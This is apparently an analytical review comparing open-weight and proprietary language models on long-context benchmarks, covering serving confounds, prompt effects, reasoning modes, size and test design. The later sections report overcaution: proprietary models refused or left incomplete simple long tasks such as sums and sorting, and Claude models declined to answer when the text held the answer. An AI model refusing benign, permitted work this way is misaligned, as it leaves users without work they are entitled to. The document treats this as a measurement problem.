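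Roig suspects that the difference between the AMD and Nvidia results came from vLLM, the open-source program that ran the models. The AMD servers used a version built in October 2025, while the Nvidia servers used one from about two months later. Roig had previously seen DeepSeek V3.1 score lower on Nvidia hardware, but that difference disappeared after controlling for the vLLM version. The study doesn't include a rerun with matching versions, so the cause remains unconfirmed.

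An error like this can reverse a result. A tester using only the AMD servers would have seen the fabrication rate at temperature zero fall from 14.4 to 7.7 per cent as the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and might have concluded that longer documents reduce fabrication.

Optional settings that make a model run faster can have smaller effects. *GLM-5.1*, a guide to running that model with the serving program SGLang, describes one such setting, IndexCache, which slightly lowers accuracy, and advises against using it in rigorous tests. A provider could turn it on without telling users.

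Proprietary services have similar faults, but outsiders usually learn of them only if the developer explains them. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, its system began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming million-token context window on 5 August 2025. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of the model's requests. After a change in how the system distributed traffic, the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August (InfoQ, 2025). Two other bugs overlapped with this one, and one of the two affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

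Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load and that bugs alone were responsible. A tester working that month could not have separated the bugs' effects from the models' normal behaviour. The decline in consistency with longer texts would have looked too small if the bugs had mainly affected the short-text runs, and too large if they had mainly affected the long-text runs.

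### Can a closed model support a scientific comparison?

Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models, their term for systems that show users only text going in and coming out, are unsuitable for most research on how models behave. They give three reasons:

- **Versioning.** A developer can change the system behind a model's name or withdraw it. On one test of recognising prime numbers, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60 per cent between March and June 2023. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are gone, so nobody can repeat the test on them.
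- **Credit assignment.** Hidden instructions, filters, searches or extra models may affect the reply, so a researcher can't be sure that the language model itself produced a result.
- **Information restriction.** The service doesn't reveal the model's internal workings and seldom gives full probabilities for possible replies.

In their view, a closed model can still show that some system can do a task. It can support comparisons "only in principle", if the developer solves the versioning and credit assignment problems.

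These problems don't all affect tests on long documents equally. Testers can measure retrieval reliability and the fabrication rate from the text of the answers alone, so restricted information matters little for those measures. They can reduce the versioning problem by requesting a dated version where one exists and mixing short and long texts in the same session, although they can't repeat the test after the developer retires the model. Credit assignment is the hardest problem, since a tester can't tell whether the model overlooked the 45-day clause or never received it.

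Users buy the whole service, however. A law firm choosing a tool to search contracts needs to know how often it misses a clause, not why. Michaelov and colleagues partly accept this argument. They write that if the versioning problem were solved, researchers could compare closed models "as complete commercial products", but could not reliably explain why one did better. They also recommend studying deployed systems when the research concerns how those systems affect people.

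The objection concerns whether proprietary models themselves lose less accuracy on long texts than open-weight models of the same size, and why. The reply instead concerns which service loses less accuracy between 1,000 and 30,000 words, on a given date and with given settings.

Renting an open-weight model makes both questions harder. The 11 Llama endpoints that failed the equality test and the 24 that scored below their references suggest that using a hosting company does not resolve the versioning problem. Michaelov and colleagues state that it does, and propose it for researchers without their own hardware. Comparisons of whole services also need to name the provider, because gpt-oss-120b alone ranges from 78 to 104 per cent of its reference across providers.

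The choice of which copy of the open-weight model to test can therefore favour either the open-weight or the proprietary model. A carefully configured private copy may make the open-weight model look better than the service most people would use, while a poorly configured endpoint may make it look worse. Testing both would show how much of the open-weight model's decline comes from the way a provider runs it, but only the developer can run that check on a proprietary model.

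## Open-weight and proprietary models tested side by side

Several studies have given open-weight and proprietary models the same tests on long texts, with mixed results. In a 2024 test, the proprietary GPT-4o lost less accuracy than an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, but about as much as one with 70 billion. In a 2026 test, an open-weight DeepSeek model kept more of its accuracy than two of three proprietary models. Neither study matched the models by size.

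### GPT-4o against open-weight models of several sizes

*L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers the lengths closest to the range from 1,000 to 30,000 words. The researchers asked GPT-4o and four open-weight models the same questions with texts of up to 8,000, 8,000 to 16,000, and 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the longest texts were about 12,000 to 24,000 words. They lengthened texts by adding other passages from the same collection, but left out any that shared too many names with the question and its source. The added passages were therefore closer to filler than to distractors.

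The table compares the shortest and longest texts. The score is recall, which measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply.

| Model | HotpotQA (multi-hop questions) | LoCoMo (long conversations) | NarrativeQA (stories and film scripts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.7 → 89.6 | 68.1 → 68.8 | 62.6 → 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.4 → 85.3 | 73.2 → 57.9 | 63.4 → 62.9 |
| Qwen2 57B-A14B | 85.6 → 62.9 | 63.8 → 59.3 | 58.5 → 53.4 |
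| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.3 → 67.8 | 68.7 → 61.3 | 62.0 → 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70.4 → 55.6 | 55.2 → 43.9 | 56.2 → 57.0 |

On HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B lost 17.5 points, which Tang and colleagues describe as around 20. GPT-4o lost 6 and Llama 3.1 70B lost 4. If GPT-4o is also a large model, size alone could explain why it lost fewer points than the 8B model.

Size explains the other results less well. On LoCoMo, the 70B model lost 15 points, twice as many as the 8B model, while GPT-4o lost none. Qwen2 57B-A14B lost 23 points on HotpotQA, more than any other model, although it has seven times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 8B. On NarrativeQA, most models' scores hardly changed.

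Tang and colleagues conclude that irrelevant text affects open-weight models more than proprietary ones, but their sample is small for that claim. Each task has 200 test items across three lengths, or about 67 per length. If the questions were different at each length, the 11-point difference between GPT-4o's and Llama 3.1 8B's declines on HotpotQA would have a margin of error of about 17 points. Reusing the same questions makes the margin smaller, but it may still be close to 11 points.

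The models also had to cite a numbered passage for each statement, and a language-inference program checked whether the passage supported the statement. The next table gives the citation score, which falls when a statement lacks support or a citation is irrelevant.

| Model | NarrativeQA | HotpotQA | Summaries of government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.1 → 33.3 | 65.7 → 63.8 | 56.7 → 44.5 |
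| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.2 → 47.5 | 67.5 → 49.2 | 57.6 → 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 → 40.3 | 51.8 → 40.8 | 57.1 → 18.5 |

On NarrativeQA, GPT-4o gave slightly better answers with the longest texts, but its citation score fell by 29 points, far more than either Llama model's. It may have memorized some of the stories, or it may have found the right passage and cited the wrong one. On the summaries, GPT-4o lost 12 points and both Llama models lost about 39, so the 70B model's size didn't help it. This is GPT-4o's clearest advantage in the study.

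OpenAI's o1-mini, another proprietary model, did much worse than GPT-4o. In the main version of the test, which used texts of up to 48,000 tokens, o1-mini scored 57 per cent on a task with evidence scattered through the text. GPT-4o scored 92 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B scored 89 per cent.

### An open-weight model that held up well

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) compared the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 with three cheaper proprietary models. They added invented facts about the characters to Balzac's novels so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Some questions asked for a fact as written, some required an inference from it, and others tested whether the model would make something up.

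Every model was tested at ten input lengths, from 10 to 100 per cent of its own context window, with the facts placed at ten depths. Each cell in the table gives the average score over all lengths, followed by the score at the full window.

| Model | Window in tokens | Facts as written | Inferences | Replies without fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99.4, 99.0 | 93.6, 92.0 | 86.7, 84.0 |
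| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 98.4, 99.0 | 98.5, 98.0 | 86.5, 86.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 96.4, 89.0 | 95.8, 88.0 | 74.1, 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 78.7, 68.0 | 58.5, 48.0 | 83.2, 78.0 |

DeepSeek V3.2's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores stayed nearly level as context grew, while GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse when their context windows were full. But Gemini's window is eight times as long as DeepSeek's, and GPT-5 mini's scores dropped sharply only above 100,000 tokens, a length that DeepSeek barely exceeded. Comparing DeepSeek with Haiku is fairer, because their ranges of context length largely overlap and Haiku's average is already 21 points lower than DeepSeek's on facts as written.

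Measuring length as a share of the context window also means that the models' shortest texts differ in length. A sixty-page document of 30,000 words, or about 40,000 tokens, takes up 31 per cent of DeepSeek's window but 4 per cent of Gemini's. Gemini's shortest test text was 100,000 tokens, so the study doesn't show how it performs on a document that short.

The models probably differ a lot in size too. If V3.2 is as large as V3.1 and Li's estimates are roughly right, the open-weight model had at least twice as many parameters as GPT-5 mini and at least seven times as many as Haiku 4.5.

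### Declining to answer and guessing

Two models can lose the same number of points on long texts for different reasons. One may start replying that the text has no answer, while the other starts giving wrong answers. The best-known evidence of this comes from Chroma, whose distractor tests Gao and colleagues cited. Chroma makes a database that finds passages for language models, so it has an interest in showing that long inputs cause problems.

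In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, of which only Qwen3 8B, 32B and 235B-A22B were open-weight. In one experiment, they asked the models what writing advice a college classmate had given and hid the answer in a long collection of essays or scientific papers. They wrote eight versions of the answer, some worded much like the question and others less so, and tested each at eight input lengths and eleven positions in the text.

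Most of the stronger models found even the less similar needles in short texts. As the texts got longer, scores fell faster for those needles than for the others. The needle's position made no notable difference. Shuffling the sentences in the surrounding text raised scores for all 18 models, perhaps because a coherent essay draws more of the model's attention.

A second experiment used an easy needle, which said that the classmate's best tip was to write every week. The researchers added up to four distractors, such as a college professor's best tip or the classmate's worst one. One distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the drops were larger in longer contexts.

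Among the proprietary models, Claude models had the lowest rates of wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to respond that they could find no answer. GPT models had the highest rates and often gave confident wrong answers. Both kinds of response count as retrieval failures because the text contained the answer.

Hong and colleagues also asked 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. They ran each question with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every family did worse with the full history, and the Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they declined to answer. In one case, Sonnet 4 replied that the history gave no dates for a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, although it gave both. A score that counted only wrong answers could have ranked the Claude models very differently.

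Hong and colleagues don't calculate a gap between open-weight and proprietary models. They tested only three open-weight models, all from the Qwen family, so a gap would be weak evidence about other open-weight models. They used YaRN to extend the Qwen models' context window from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens, which may make their decline look smaller.

The wording of the prompt can change how often a model declines to answer. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili repeated their whole test with an instruction to say when the text had no answer. Their ordinary prompt had asked for the most logical answer or a reasonable inference, which may have encouraged guessing.

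| Model | Fabrication rate, ordinary → strict prompt | Facts as written at the full window, ordinary → strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 25.9% → 10.2% | 89% → 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.3% → 8.8% | 99% → 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5% → 13.0% | 99% → 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.8% → 17.6% | 68% → 67% |

The strict prompt cut GPT-5 mini's fabrication rate by more than half, but the model also began to deny facts that were in the text. Its score at the full window was 7 points below its average over all lengths with the ordinary prompt and 18 points below with the strict one. DeepSeek fabricated less and lost very little accuracy with the strict prompt, so its advantage over GPT-5 mini on long texts was much larger than with the ordinary prompt. How much a model's score declines on long texts can therefore depend on whether the prompt tells it not to guess.

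### Larger and newer models

*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) reports results for 11 models, of which only Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout are open-weight. The length limit was 128,000 words separated by spaces, rather than tokens, so the longest texts were about four times as long as the sixty-page bundle of contracts. The table shows results for two of the five tasks and the average over all five. The two tasks use questions from SQuAD and HotpotQA with many unrelated passages added.

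| Model | SQuAD | HotpotQA | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88 | 70 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82 | 64 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85 | 55 | 52.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78 | 55 | 51.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68 | 47 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56 | 41 | 39.5 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 59 | 37 | 39.2 |

Maverick came fifth and Scout eighth. With 100 questions per task, the 10-point difference between GPT-4.1 and Maverick on SQuAD is about as large as its margin of error. Maverick has 402 billion parameters in total, 17 billion of them active, according to The Decoder (2025), but Mai and Attia give no sizes for the proprietary models.

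They tested only one length, so their scores don't show how much any model declined. The ranking was also very similar to their leaderboard ranking for general ability, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so the test may mostly show which models are better overall.

ATLAS, by Huang and colleagues, covers newer models and a wider range of lengths. It tests 26 models, counting a model with reasoning on and off as two. The score for 8,000 to 128,000 tokens combines the area under the degradation curve on seven kinds of task with results from two sets of documents at their natural lengths. The table also gives the score for the range extended to a million tokens, and the share of the first score lost by extending it.

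| Model | Kind | 8K–128K | 8K–1M | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Proprietary | 77.1 | 70.6 | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Proprietary | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open-weight | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | Open-weight | 71.0 | 54.4 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Proprietary | 69.9 | 51.9 | 26% |
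| Kimi K2.6, reasoning | Open-weight | 64.4 | 50.5 | 22% |

Over the shorter range, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 1.7 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.2 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first difference is within the margin of error, but the second is well outside it. Because the scores are averages, they don't show how much a model declined before 128,000 tokens. Texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens account for only a fifth of the weight in the length-based tasks.

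Extending the range lowered scores by an average of 15 per cent for the eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and by an average of 25 per cent for the six open-weight models tested in reasoning mode. These figures understate the losses on longer texts because both ranges include the same scores from the two document sets.

The extra loss among open-weight models may come partly from small context windows. Huang and colleagues removed the middle of any text longer than a model's window, so a small window alone could lower the score. Between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 66.4 to 54.4, and the open-weight GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 to 7.0. Huang and colleagues say that sudden drops like these combine the effects of weakness on long texts and of texts overflowing the window. A sixty-page bundle of contracts would be short enough to avoid this overflow.

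Versions of a model from the same company can also differ more than open-weight and proprietary models do as groups. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 26 per cent when the range was extended, and Opus 4.6 lost 8 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro declined less than Opus 4.5 but more than Opus 4.6, so whether the open-weight or the proprietary model comes out ahead depends on which version of Opus is used.

A model's overall score can hide a weakness at finding facts. In ATLAS, the retrieval task repeats similar requests throughout a conversation and asks for one particular reply. Kimi K2.6 scored only 36 on this task at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, although its overall score was 64. GPT-5.2 scored 88 over the same range but only 47 at lengths up to a million tokens, while its score for learning from examples in the text stayed near 98.

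### Reasoning mode as a confound

Users and testers can often turn a model's reasoning on or off. Huang and colleagues tested three open-weight models with reasoning on and off, which shows how much the setting matters when the weights are the same.

| Model | 8K–128K, reasoning off → on | Share lost when extended to 1M, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.1 → 71.0 | 20% → 23% |
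| Kimi K2.5 | 60.1 → 64.3 | 32% → 27% |
| GLM-5 | 49.5 → 64.3 | 25% → 31% |

Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5-397B's score by 7.9 points, more than the 6.8 points that still separated it from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

All eight proprietary models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ran in reasoning mode, but only six of the 17 open-weight entries did. Over the shorter range, the proprietary models averaged 74 points and the open-weight entries averaged 54, a gap of 20 points. If the open-weight average includes only the six entries with reasoning, it rises to 67 and the gap shrinks to 7. Some of that 13-point change comes from leaving out older and smaller models rather than from reasoning mode.

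Reasoning has a less consistent effect on decline. Across all 26 entries, those with reasoning usually lost a smaller share of their scores when the range was extended. But among the three models tested with and without reasoning, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5 lost a larger share with it on, while Kimi K2.5 lost a smaller one. Differences between the models probably explain part of the overall pattern.

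Hong and colleagues found that thinking modes improved scores with both the full conversation history and the short extracts, but didn't close the gap between the two. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test in which many thinking models did worse than the base models they came from, even with an extra 16,000 tokens of output, because they used up the extra tokens without making much progress or simplified the problem too far.

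Both models in a comparison have to use the same reasoning-effort setting, but matching the label may not be enough, because one developer's "high" setting can produce far more text than another's. A fairer test would report how many tokens each model generated and check how many answers reached the output limit.

### Tracking changes through a long text

Current open-weight and proprietary models do well on many recall tasks, even with very long inputs. Yen and colleagues tested 30 models on texts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, all counted with the same tokenizer. The stronger open-weight models scored above 90 per cent on recall tasks at 128,000 tokens. The leading proprietary models, including GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored near the maximum at 512,000. On an easy retrieval task at 40,000 tokens, any gap between good models of the two kinds may therefore be too small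 to measure.

The models had much more trouble when the answer depended on everything that had happened in the text. In one task, balls sit under cups, the text describes a long series of swaps, and the model must say where the balls end up. In the other two, it must keep count of piles of coins or follow orders in a market. On these three tasks, the proprietary models often did no better than simple strategies such as guessing. The open-weight models also scored near or below such baselines on much of the benchmark.

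Some models' scores fell by as much as 80 per cent when the context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. But the main charts show proprietary models at 512,000 tokens and open-weight ones at 128,000, so the two sets of bars can't be compared directly.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates such tasks into four levels of difficulty in a test called StateBench. A contract and its amendments can illustrate them:

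1. The contract sets the notice period at 45 days, and nothing changes it.
2. An amendment replaces the 45 days with 60.
3. An amendment extends the current period by 15 days, so the reader has to know what it was.
4. An amendment swaps the notice periods of two agreements, so the reader has to know both.

The open-weight models, which included two versions of Olmo 3 7B, did well at the first level, did clearly worse at the second and failed completely at the fourth. Proprietary Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well at the first two levels. At the third and fourth, their scores fell steeply as the number of changes grew, dropping almost to zero on the hardest problems.

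The proprietary models therefore had a clear lead at the second level, but a 7-billion-parameter model is a poor match for a developer's leading model. StateBench also tests sequences of up to 64,000 changes, whereas a real contract might have five amendments. The third level still matters for contracts because a model that finds the original 45-day clause may miss a later extension and report an outdated period.

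### Refusals as missing data

Proprietary models sometimes refuse to attempt a test, as Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) found in *Staying on Task*, a study from the chip company Nvidia. They gave models simple but very long tasks, such as solving thousands of sums line by line or sorting lists of identifiers. The required output was about as long as the input, and they instructed the models not to think.

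In trial runs, proprietary models often returned refusals, incomplete work or requests for clarification, so Willette and colleagues left them out of the results. The open-weight models that completed the full test lost an average of 63 per cent of their accuracy as the combined input and output grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Accuracy fell from 91 to 55 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which did best, and from 88 to 44 per cent for Qwen3.5 122B-A10B.

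These figures can't show whether proprietary models would have declined less. A user who needs the sums done might reasonably count a refusal as a failure, but a researcher can't use it to measure how well a model keeps track of its place in a long text.

The measured decline in accuracy can depend on how testers count refusals. In an invented example, a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly on short texts. On long texts, it refuses 10 and answers 81 of the other 90 correctly. Its accuracy on long texts is 90 per cent if refusals are left out, a decline of 5 points, but 81 per cent if they count as failures, a decline of 14 points. Reporting both figures would show how much the treatment of refusals affects the result.

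Refusals probably have little effect on the results of most of the tests on finding facts. Hong and colleagues recorded only 69 refusals in 194,480 requests, or 0.035 per cent. Yen and colleagues discarded requests that a provider's service refused, which were under 4 per cent of the total. These exclusions could still matter if they were concentrated in one model or at one length.

Refusals were more common when Hong and colleagues asked models to copy a long string of repeated words. The open-weight Qwen3 8B failed to attempt 4.2 per cent of these tasks, compared with 2.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 2.6 per cent for GPT-4.1, so open-weight models can produce missing data too. GPT-4.1's refusals typically began at around 2,500 words. The researchers excluded these refusals from the scores, which makes GPT-4.1's decline look smaller than it would if they counted as failures. They dropped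 GPT-3.5 Turbo entirely because a content filter blocked 60 per cent of its replies.

The score should include replies that the text doesn't contain the answer, because these are not refusals. Testers who discard them along with refusals would remove many of the Claude models' errors in the conversation test, as well as correct replies to unanswerable questions.

### How close the sizes are

None of these comparisons pairs an open-weight model with a proprietary one known to be the same size. The mismatch may be very large in ATLAS, where Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters and the low end of Li's estimate for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 trillion.

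Yen and colleagues test OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and proprietary GPT 5.6 models, and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 and proprietary Gemini 3.5 Flash. But neither company has published the sizes of its proprietary models.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B is unusual among proprietary models because its name gives its parameter count. A tester could pair it with Llama 3.1 8B, which also came out in 2024, and ask both the same questions about the same texts at 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 words. The results would cover only two small, old models, and running the test would require access to Flash-8B through Google's service.
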